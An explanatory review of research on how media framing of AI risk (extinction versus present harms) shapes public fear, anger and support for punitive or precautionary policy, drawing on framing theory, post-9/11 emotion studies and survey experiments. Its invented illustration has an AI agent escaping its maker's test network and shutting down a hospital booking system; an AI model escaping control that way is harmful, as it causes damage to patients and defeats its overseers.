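# How media framing of AI risk affects public attitudes and support for punitive measures

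## What a frame is, what counts as punitive, and how effects are measured

Media framing of AI risk is how journalists, campaign groups, politicians and AI companies present the dangers of artificial intelligence to the public. Some describe AI as a technology that may escape human control and kill most or all people. Others write about damage it does now, such as job loss, biased decisions, deepfakes or harm to children, and others treat AI development as a race that the United States or China must win. Communication scholars, political scientists and pollsters have studied how these descriptions affect readers, and in particular whether readers only worry more or also want someone punished. The findings matter to campaign groups that want a pause in AI development, because talk of extinction may win support for one, and to AI companies, because it may turn people against them.

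### The four parts of a frame

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Researchers on AI news still use this definition. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them guilty of atheistic aggression and endorsed US support for the other side.

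Now take an invented AI story. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) slips out of the test network of its maker, a company called Meridale, and knocks out a hospital's booking system for six hours. Two reporters with the same facts might write these sentences:

| Function | Extinction frame | Immediate-harm frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "For six hours nobody at Meridale could stop its runaway agent. A stronger successor could escape for good and kill everyone." | "Some 340 patients lost their appointments when a Meridale program shut down a hospital's booking system." |
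| Cause | "Companies are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control." | "Meridale skipped a routine check on the program's network access." |
| Judgement | "No firm has the right to gamble with every human life." | "The company put its launch date ahead of sick people." |
| Remedy | "Governments should halt work on stronger models until someone can show how to control them." | "The regulator should fine Meridale." |

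Both reporters could be accurate about the six hours, but one leaves out the patients and the other leaves out the successor. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) draw a similar distinction between narratives that predict doomsday and narratives that warn of present damage.

The first reporter could have ended the extinction story by calling for prison for Meridale's executives instead of a halt, and the second could have ended the hospital story by calling for compulsory safety tests instead of a fine. If an experiment finds that readers of the hospital version support fines more, the reason may be the sick people, the named culprit, or the sentence that calls for a fine. To find out which, a researcher has to change one row of the table at a time.

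Real articles do not always perform all four functions, and Entman did not require them to. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, used a typology of science news whose "runaway science" frame covers both fatalism, in which no remedy exists, and calls for precaution against catastrophe. Some functions are also harder for readers and coders to identify than others. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) turned the four functions into a codebook and tested it on 30 headlines. The two coders agreed well on the problem (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on the remedy (0.67).

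In a well-known experiment that Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that a frame can change a choice. A disease threatens 600 people. When the experimenters said a programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% preferred it. These two descriptions contain the same information, but the two Meridale stories contain different information. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may be learning of that danger for the first time, so experiments with texts like the Meridale stories measure the combined effect of emphasis and new information.

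Entman also warned that a frame in a text may not influence its audience, since people bring their existing ideas to what they read.

### How alarming AI news is

Extinction is a small part of AI coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to list the harms in each. It found harms in 16,312 articles. Societal risks such as job loss and election deception appeared in 50.6% of those, and existential risks in 7.24%, or under 3% of the whole collection. These figures are approximate because the model gave about one harm in seven a plainly wrong label when checked against human coders. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three US dailies, similarly found more emphasis on current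 impacts than on speculative futures.

Whether the coverage is negative overall depends on where one looks and what one counts. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models rate 8,924 AI articles from 12 English-language news organisations, up to September 2024. They estimate that 33.1% of North American AI articles were negative, against 12.8 to 14.7% in outlets from China, India and the Middle East. But North American articles on other subjects came out worse still, at 40.8%, so much of the gloom may belong to North American journalism in general. (There is some reason for doubt about that comparison. The rating question in the paper's appendix concerns how the story presents AI, an odd thing to ask about an article on something else.)

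Other samples of coverage are more positive. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 on AI in Danish companies and judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint on 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, reports that 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative. Business coverage and headlines alone are probably less negative than AI coverage as a whole.

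Optimistic coverage seems to have declined since then. In *Perceptions of AI*, a study by the commercial media-monitoring firm CARMA, Sanchis (2026) found that 47% of 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 were optimistic, down from 57% in 2025. The main worries also shifted from the loss of human oversight in 2025 to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026. None of these collections covers anything after June 2026.

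Entman objected to this kind of tallying because it gives every negative remark the same weight. One front-page story about extinction may reach more people than fifty notes on office software. Researchers also can't infer public attitudes from the tone of the press. In Chile, Bucchi and colleagues found that fear became less prominent in AI news after the release of ChatGPT, and surveys there showed more people seeing AI as an opportunity. Worldwide, Sanchis found that negative coverage rose in 2026 while public trust in AI also rose, from 26% to 30%. Attitudes moved in the same direction as coverage in Chile but in the opposite direction worldwide, and neither case shows whether one caused the other.

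### Precaution, punishment and the measures in between

A precautionary measure aims to prevent harm, while a punitive measure penalises someone whom people blame for it. A rough test is whether the measure would make sense if nobody had done anything wrong. Safety tests before release, licences for developers, a slowdown and a pause all would, but a fine, a prison term for an executive or a sanction against a country for its government's actions would not.

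Liability is harder to classify as punitive or not. A liability rule makes a developer pay for damage its system causes, which compensates the victim but also hurts the company. Damages that equal the victim's losses are mostly compensation, but American courts can sometimes add punitive damages as punishment. The prospect of either may also make developers more careful, so liability can serve as a precaution too. When a poll finds that most people want AI companies to be liable, some of them may want victims compensated and others may want the companies punished.

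A ban on building AI far more capable than humans is precautionary because it applies to everyone and blames nobody. Adding a ten-year prison sentence makes the law partly punitive, though only for people who break it. Many respondents might support the ban but oppose the prison sentence, and a survey that asks about both in one question cannot separate the two views. Limits on selling advanced chips to China can be precautionary or punitive, depending on whether a supporter wants to keep a dangerous capability from a rival or retaliate against it.

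Fear of AI, distrust of a company and the wish to punish it are also separate attitudes. One reader of the Meridale story may fear the next agent but still think the company's engineers are honest people with a hard job, and so want a pause but see no point in a fine. Another may have no fear of AI but disbelieve Meridale's account of the six hours and cancel a subscription. A third may think Meridale hurt patients through carelessness and should be punished, whether or not the next product becomes any safer. Fear of AI doesn't require someone to blame, whereas distrust and the wish to punish are forms of hostility towards a particular person, company or country. The wish to punish also depends on an attribution of responsibility, which is a judgement about who or what caused the harm and should answer for it. Research after the September 11 attacks found that fear and anger differ too. A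 study that measures only how worried people are therefore doesn't measure whether they want anyone punished.

### How a survey experiment isolates an effect

People who read a lot about AI extinction may have been anxious before they started, so comparing them with other people does little to show that the reading made them anxious. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning the text each respondent reads.

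Suppose a computer randomly picks 500 of 1,000 participants to read the extinction version of the Meridale story, while the other 500, the control group, read something about gardening. Everyone then rates from 1 to 7 how far they agree that the government should fine AI companies. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hardly differ in age, party or earlier opinions of AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the reason is what they read.

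Suppose that the extinction readers average 4.5 and the control group 4.2. The estimated effect is the difference in means, 0.3 points. To judge how far luck could have produced it, researchers need to know how much people within each group disagree. Let the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, be 1.6 in both. The standard error of the difference, roughly how far the estimate would stray from the true effect in a typical repetition, is then

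√(1.6²/500 + 1.6²/500) ≈ 0.10

and the 95% interval is 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or about 0.1 to 0.5. If researchers ran the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Zero lies outside this one, so the result counts as statistically significant. With only 100 people in each group, the same averages would give a standard error of 0.23 and an interval from −0.14 to 0.74, which is compatible with no effect at all.

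A statistically significant effect can still be small. The control group in this example already averages above the midpoint of the scale, so most of the support for fines was there before anyone read about extinction. When the comparison is with a gardening text, the 0.3 difference also includes any effect of being reminded of AI. A framing effect in the strict sense is the difference between presenting the same issue in one way and in another. To measure that, researchers have to compare the extinction readers with the readers of the hospital version.

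Most respondents read one text and answer within minutes, whereas people outside a survey usually encounter competing frames. Bucchi and colleagues cite a review of longitudinal studies which concluded that framing effects can outlast the first exposure, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people also encounter competing frames.

### Preregistration and the problem of many tests

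A researcher who asks twenty questions and finds an effect on one can report only that one. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan with their hypotheses, questions and method of analysis, and readers can later check the paper against it.

It does not remove luck. The usual test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the text had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In the Meridale example p is about 0.003. But 5% of tests will be significant even when the text has no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses over three studies (18, 27 and 24). If all 69 effects were zero, three or four would still look significant on average.

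The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Bucchi and colleagues used it when they compared eight emotions across news topics. For 69 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0007, and the Meridale result, which easily passes at 0.05, would fail. Small real effects fail too under such a strict threshold. Researchers can also disagree about which tests to count together. There is a stronger case for applying the ordinary threshold to a single main hypothesis named in advance than to the fortieth item on a list.

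### What polls and single events can add

Pollsters usually ask everyone the same question. With a good sample, a poll shows how many people hold a view at a given date, which an experiment on volunteers often cannot. A series of polls shows change but does not establish its cause. If worry about AI rises by eight points in a month of grim headlines, the headlines or the incidents they reported may have caused the rise.

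Survey questions also frame the issues they ask about. Entman cites research by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A pollster who asks about "holding reckless AI companies accountable" should expect more support for penalties than one who asks about "fines for software developers".

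A single event, such as an attack on someone who works in AI, can prove that hostility sometimes turns violent, and the attacker's writings may show which ideas preceded the attack. But this doesn't establish that those ideas caused it, since nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without them, and many other people encountered the same ideas and attacked no one.

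## Fear, anger and punishment after the September 11 attacks

In the autumn of 2001 most Americans were concerned about another terrorist attack, but frightened people and angry people wanted different things from their government. Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff, then at Carnegie Mellon University, randomly chose which emotion people would dwell on before answering questions about terrorism. Their main paper, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, appeared in 2003. The research is relevant to AI risk because a story about human extinction can also leave readers afraid, angry or both, and the two feelings may lead to different demands.

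### A national experiment on fear and anger

The participants came from a panel that the survey firm Knowledge Networks had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. They answered at home through WebTV, a device that connects a television to the internet. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the team first surveyed them nine days after the attacks and ran the experiment about eight weeks later.

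A companion paper, *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, 2006), gives the details. The team invited 1,786 people on 10 November, and 973 of them, aged 13 to 88, gave usable answers by the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned 312 to anger, 334 to sadness and 327 to fear. Carnegie Mellon's newsletter mentions only fear and anger, with half the sample in each. People in the anger group had to describe the one thing about the attacks that made them angriest, in enough detail that a reader might get angry too.

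The researchers also showed participants real news coverage. *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Lerner's recollection that the team ran pilot tests to find clips that triggered fear and others that triggered anger.

People in the fear group saw greater risks from terrorism than people in the anger group, who were less inclined to take precautions and more inclined to favour aggressive policies. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that conciliation appealed more to frightened participants, while deportation appealed more to angry ones. These policy differences remained when the researchers allowed for political leaning, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). People who were already angry before any prompting were also more optimistic.

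These reactions came when people perceived a very high risk of terrorism. On average, respondents gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year, and gave the "average American" a 48% chance. Taken literally, the second figure means that terrorists would directly affect more than 130 million people. The alarm was fairly specific, though. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to the same respondents' risk estimates for terrorism but not for ordinary dangers such as violent crime.

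Small and colleagues wanted to know whether anger also makes people look for someone to blame. Five coders, who did not know which group each participant belonged to, read the written answers and marked every cause of the attacks that they mentioned. In the anger group 73.1% named at least one cause, against 33.3% in the sadness group and 36.6% in the fear group, although angry and sad participants wrote about equally long answers. About three quarters of the causes were the terrorists themselves, and 7% were the US government or people in it. (The paper's overall share of 57.5% for anger and sadness together doesn't fit its separate figures, which average about 53%. The gap between the groups is much too large for this to matter.)

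It is unclear whether anger itself made people name culprits. Participants rated their anger from 0 to 8 at the end, and the anger group averaged 5.40 against 4.82 in the sadness group, a small difference compared with the gap of 40 percentage points in naming causes. Another explanation is that people explaining their anger about a mass murder will mention the murderers, while people explaining their sadness will mention the dead. News stories have the same problem, since a story that makes readers angry at a company will usually name the company.

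The experiment also had no neutral group, because the researchers thought it impossible to evoke neutral feelings about the attacks. It therefore shows that fear and anger have different effects, but not whether fear makes people gentler, or anger makes them harsher, than they would otherwise be.

### How appraisals lead to caution or punishment

Lerner and her colleagues expected these results because of appraisal theory. In this theory, emotions follow from how people evaluate, or appraise, what is happening to them, and then influence their later judgements. The steps are roughly these:

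1. Something bad happens or seems about to happen. People form a view, often without deliberating, of how certain the situation is, how far anyone can control it and whether someone is to blame.
2. If the situation seems uncertain and out of their control, they feel fear. If they are sure what happened, feel able to do something about it and can point to a blameworthy agent, they feel anger.
3. The emotion carries its appraisals over to the next judgement. Frightened people see new risks as unpredictable and therefore large, while angry people see them as manageable and therefore smaller.
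4. Frightened people then choose whatever seems safest. Angry people are readier to take a risk, and because their anger is about blame, they want the culprit to pay.

Suppose a river floods a town. Residents who blame heavy rain will worry about the next storm and ask for a higher wall. If they learn that the mayor had sold the town's pumps, many will want the mayor taken to court. The damage is the same in both cases, and residents who hear about the pumps may even feel safer, because the town can buy new ones.

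The evidence does not fully fit the last part of this account. In earlier laboratory work on everyday mishaps such as missing a cab, Dacher Keltner, Phoebe Ellsworth and Kari Edwards found that anger made people blame individuals, while sadness made them blame circumstances. After September 11, anger increased both kinds of explanation. In the anger group, 58.0% blamed people, compared with 29.0% in the sadness group, and 31.1% blamed circumstances such as fanaticism or weak foreign governments, compared with 10.6%. Anger may therefore make people look for causes in general, and they may settle on a person because the news has supplied one.

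### Perceived threat and anxiety

People can also believe that a danger is serious without feeling very afraid. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) studied this distinction in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, interviewing 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002. They measured perceived threat mainly by asking how concerned people were about another attack on the United States and about biological or chemical weapons, and anxiety mainly by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

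About 86% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but only 30% had felt frightened sometimes or very often. In a statistical model of all the answers, threat and anxiety formed two separate factors with a correlation of 0.57. The two tended to rise together, but many people scored high on one and low on the other.

Huddy and colleagues then estimated how threat and anxiety were each related to support for particular policies. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of support changes when threat or anxiety rises from the 5th percentile to the 95th and everything else stays the same. The estimates are for a politically moderate white man who belongs to neither party.

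| Policy | High perceived threat | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Military action in Afghanistan | +21 | −14 |
| A leading US role in world affairs | +24 | −14 |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans | +23 | +1 (not significant) |
| More security checks for Arab visitors | +19 | +11 (not significant) |
| A national identity card | +24 | +9 (not significant) |
| Government monitoring of phone calls and emails | +16 | +7 (not significant) |

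People who perceived more threat were more likely to support every harsh measure on the list and to hold negative stereotypes of Arabs. More anxious people were more likely to oppose the war, which could have provoked more attacks on Americans. Anxiety was not clearly related to support for surveillance of Arabs, which put most respondents in no danger. Huddy and colleagues had thought that anxious people might at least want more protection at home, but found no good evidence of this. They concluded that anxious people avoid risk but do not actively support precautions.

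It would be a mistake to infer that frightening people makes them less punitive. The estimates for anxiety compare people who perceive the same threat, whereas a frightening news story would probably raise both anxiety and perceived threat. A rough calculation from the published coefficients shows how much this matters. On the model's underlying scale of support for military action, one standard deviation of threat adds 0.28 and one of anxiety subtracts 0.25. But someone who is one standard deviation more anxious than average also tends to perceive more threat, by 0.57 standard deviations. Their expected difference in support is therefore

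−0.25 + 0.57 × 0.28 ≈ −0.09

which is much closer to zero. For surveillance of Arabs, the same calculation gives 0.02 + 0.57 × 0.23 ≈ +0.15, so anxious people were on average somewhat more in favour of it than calm people. (This ignores the other variables in the model, so only the direction of the adjustment deserves much trust.)

The survey also cannot show what caused what. People who already wanted a war may have been readier to believe that another attack was coming. Critics of the war may have felt anxious about the war itself, because the questions about emotions mentioned both the attacks and the US response. Huddy and colleagues checked this second possibility in October 2002 by asking the same people only about anti-American terrorists. Those who were anxious were again more likely to oppose a war, this time in Iraq.

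This study used the question "How concerned are you?" to measure perceived threat, and most of the people who said they were concerned were not frightened. A poll that finds widespread concern about AI does not by itself show widespread fear.

### Later evidence on anger

Huddy and colleagues' analysis does not measure anger, so some of the apparent effect of perceived threat may be due to anger. Later work makes this more plausible. *An anger-based framework for understanding terrorism-driven shifts* (2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people, two of them preregistered, on why terrorism moves people towards conservative positions. Anger played the main role, and people moved to the right only on a fairly narrow range of issues. In one experiment, described in WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025), the researchers framed terrorism as a matter of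 either justice or security. *Threat, Politics, and Attitudes*, a review article, gives a similar explanation of why presidents become more popular in a crisis. Earlier accounts had stressed anxiety and the desire for security.

*Anxiety in Democratic Life*, a book chapter on public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change, reports that political anxiety increases support for protective policies, including some that may be anti-democratic. This conflicts with what Huddy and colleagues found for identity cards and surveillance, possibly because they separated anxiety from perceived threat. Researchers who make people anxious about terrorism without separating the two will measure their combined effect, which the calculation above suggests would lean towards support for protective policies.

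Fear might therefore increase support for precautionary measures, at least when people also believe the danger is real. Experiments and surveys suggest that anger increases support for punitive measures more than fear does.

### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, hostility can arise without anger or a culprit. The theory holds that people can bear knowing they will die partly because they belong to a culture that will outlast them. When reminded of death, they hold on to that culture more tightly and think less of outsiders. Rife (2025) notes in *Registered Replication Report* that the theory's advocates believe it helps explain cultural conflict and even war. If they are right, headlines about human extinction could make readers a little more hostile to foreigners, regardless of who builds the AI.

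In a 1994 study, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski, Sheldon Solomon and colleagues had American participants imagine either their own death or watching television. Those who imagined their death expressed more pro-American beliefs. Hundreds of studies on reminders of death followed. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues put the typical effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology.

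The blog Replication Index plotted the published effects and found hardly any below zero, which gave reason to doubt that figure. Small studies should sometimes produce negative estimates by chance. With 25 people in each group, about one study in seven would do so if the true effect were 0.3, but almost none would if it were 0.8. So either the effect really is large, or researchers mostly did not publish the studies that failed to find it.

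Many Labs 4, a project led by Richard Klein, repeated the 1994 study with more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories. People often suspect that replications fail because the replicators lack expertise. To test this, according to the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, some laboratories followed a protocol developed with the original authors while others designed their own. The effect did not appear with either approach. The overall effect was estimated at 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

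Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, a co-author of the original study, replied that Klein's team had departed from its preregistration. On their reading, the plan required at least 40 participants in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data in both ways and several more. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The selection that Chatard and his co-authors preferred left 699 participants, or 225 when it included only white, American-born people who strongly identified with the United States. For those 225, the estimated effect was 0.18, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.49. The Bayes factor was close to 1 because the sample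 was too small to favour either hypothesis clearly. With all 2,211 participants from the 21 laboratories, the estimate was 0.01 and the data favoured the absence of an effect by about 10 to 1. Of 45 different ways of selecting the data, 43 gave evidence against the effect, and the other two favoured it by less than 2 to 1.

So Chatard and his co-authors may have had a point about the plan, but following their reading of it still does not produce the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, one with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and one with 784 Americans online. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, pooled further failed replications and again found no effect that differed from zero. They were unsure whether the cause was their methods, online recruitment or changes in society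 since the original studies.

There is better evidence for the theory's claim that reminders of death bring thoughts of death to mind. Rife's replication, with 3,447 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries, confirmed this effect, especially when researchers measured it without a delay. It did not test whether those thoughts make people hostile. An extinction headline may well make readers think about dying, but there is little reason to expect that this alone will turn them against outsiders. A defender of the theory could still say that imagining one's death for a few minutes in a laboratory is a weak reminder compared with a real attack or a credible warning that everyone may die.

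### What the theories predict for extinction frames

Nobody in these studies read about AI, so what follows is prediction. Anger at AI companies may well be weaker than anger at al-Qaeda. Foreign enemies had carried out the September 11 attacks on purpose, whereas human extinction by AI has not happened and the companies that might cause it do not intend to. These companies also make products many readers use every day.

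Suppose one version of a story warns that AI systems may soon escape human control and kill everyone, but names nobody. A second version adds that Meridale is building such a system and that its board told the engineers to carry on despite their warnings.

Appraisal theory predicts that the version without a culprit will produce mostly fear, because the danger is uncertain, out of the reader's control and nobody's fault. Readers should judge the risk to be higher and lean towards testing or a pause, but their support for fines should change little. The Meridale version should produce more anger and more support for punishing the company. It could also make AI seem less dangerous, because angry people feel more certain and more in control. A campaign group that blames a company might therefore gain support for fines but lose some of the alarm behind its call for a pause. These predictions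 assume that readers blame Meridale rather than the AI or the government.

Huddy and colleagues' results suggest that readers' support for a measure will depend partly on whether it could put them in danger. If the story convinces readers that the threat is real, they should be more likely to support many kinds of restrictions, and penalties if there is someone to penalise. Anxiety should do little to reduce support for fining Meridale, since a fine puts no reader in danger, but it should do more to reduce support for a confrontation with China that could end in retaliation. The version without a culprit might still affect hostility somewhat, because older research that Huddy and colleagues review links even impersonal threats, such as economic hard times, to authoritarian attitudes.

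Terror management theory predicts that American readers of either version will become more attached to the United States and colder towards foreigners. Its prediction for their feelings about Meridale is less clear. If Meridale is an American company, they might defend it as one of their own or condemn it for betraying the country's values. Given the replications, the safest forecast is that any effects the theory predicts will be close to zero.

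An experiment could test these predictions by giving some people the Meridale version and others the version without a culprit, then asking separately about fear, anger, the perceived risk from AI, support for a pause and support for fines. It would be evidence against appraisal theory if the Meridale readers were angrier but judged the risk to be as high as the other readers did. Testing terror management theory would also require a control group who read nothing about death, and a question asking all participants how they feel about a country that neither story mentions.

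## Extinction headlines tested on 10,800 people

Critics have warned for years that talk of AI causing human extinction may make people care less about present harms, such as biased hiring programs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, described in their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They measured how people judge the risks of AI but did not ask about punishment. The results are still relevant to punishment because people usually want to punish someone for damage already done. If extinction headlines made readers think less about that damage, support for fines might fall even as fear of AI rose.

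### The distraction hypothesis

According to the distraction hypothesis, focusing on a speculative future catastrophe takes attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi trace this worry to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar complaint about stories of superintelligence. One said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make such scenarios very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they are the greatest risk.

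The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms became prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects the main versions. A Nature editorial claimed that doomsday talk encourages a race between nations, weakens calls for regulation and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the attention to go to misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. David Thorstad wrote in a blog post that political leaders use future dangers to hide their failure to deal with present ones.

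Many of these critics think that extinction talk suits technology companies, but people at those companies have also argued that it is a distraction. Nick Clegg did so as Meta's president of global affairs, and a Google vice president co-wrote an essay on the same theme, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie). This is a little awkward for the critics, though companies may have different interests.

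Swoboda and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the Nature editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

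Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines could distract the public from other AI risks. If readers took bias or job losses less seriously, politicians would have less reason to act on them. A survey of newspaper readers can't reveal much about investors, executives or politicians.

### Four groups, five headlines and three questions

All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part in more than one study.

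| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2024) | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the United States | 1,500 in the United States, 1,500 in the United Kingdom | 4,800 in the United States |
| Main ratings | Capability | Likelihood and impact | Capability, likelihood and impact |
| Statements rated for each kind of outcome | One, picked at random | One, picked at random | All, in random order |

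Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines came from the press, but ChatGPT rewrote all of them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers. This made the test somewhat less realistic, since a tabloid headline about killer robots may affect people differently from a sober paraphrase.

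Participants then rated statements about existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. The capability question in Study 1 asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each of them, which combines two questions. It is hard to know how someone should answer if they think AI could wipe out humanity but that people will prevent it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem, and in Study 2 they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions and asked about capability on both a five-point and a ten-point scale.

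Because the likelihood question covers only the next ten years, it can miss some changes of mind. If the headlines convinced a participant that AI will destroy humanity in 2050, that participant could still truthfully give the same answer as before.

### A small rise in the perceived danger of catastrophe

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. On the five-point scale, Hoes and Gilardi estimate the effect at 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, and both results remain significant after adjustment for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.00 and 0.01). On the ten-point scale in Study 3, the effect was 0.31 points, which was significant before adjustment (p = 0.04) but not after (adjusted p = 0.25).

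The result on the ten-point scale is weaker even before the adjustment. Five headlines in a row raised the average rating by 0.31 on that scale, about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, compared with 0.25 on the five-point scale, about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5. Both increases are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

For existential harm, the article gives regression estimates only for the capability question, which its authors had found ambiguous. These estimates do not show whether readers came to think a catastrophe was more probable or only more conceivable, a difference that would presumably matter to campaigners for a pause.

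In Study 3, people rated existential harms well below immediate harms, and also below benefits, on both capability and likelihood, but they rated all three about the same on impact. That is odd if the question is taken literally, because the end of humanity ought to score far higher than job losses. Perhaps most ratings were already near the top of the scale, or perhaps people find it hard to imagine the consequences of something they don't expect to happen.

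None of the three questions measured how worried people were, yet Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, objects that people who rate immediate harms as more likely are not necessarily more concerned about them. The objection is fair, since someone can think a cold is more likely than a plane crash and still be more afraid of the crash. Huddy and colleagues' survey after September 11 showed that ratings of risk are a poor substitute for questions about emotions.

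### Mixed results for immediate harms

If the distraction hypothesis were right, people who read the extinction headlines would have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows the changes Hoes and Gilardi estimated. A p-value shown as 0.00 is below 0.005.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
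| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only one that remains significant after adjustment is an increase. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as a sign that extinction headlines clearly raise concern about immediate harms too, arguing that a new reason to find AI scary seldom makes the old reasons less scary. That may well be true, but the data support it only weakly, because the significant increase comes from Study 1, whose question was ambiguous, and the corresponding effect in Study 3 was a third smaller and lost significance after adjustment.

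The exception is perceived impact in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, the largest change in the table. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the threshold. The adjustment is somewhat suspect here because Hoes and Gilardi wanted to show that there was no effect, and a stricter threshold makes that easier. They had also named distraction as a hypothesis in advance in each study, so this result should arguably be judged by its unadjusted p-value, which is highly significant.

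The best reason to discount the fall is that it did not happen again. In Study 3 the estimate was +0.11. A p-value of 0.45 means that an estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be about

0.11 / 0.76 ≈ 0.145

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.39. Similar calculations for capability and likelihood on the ten-point scale give lower limits of about −0.1 and −0.2. Study 3 is therefore good evidence against any fall of more than about 0.2 points on these scales.

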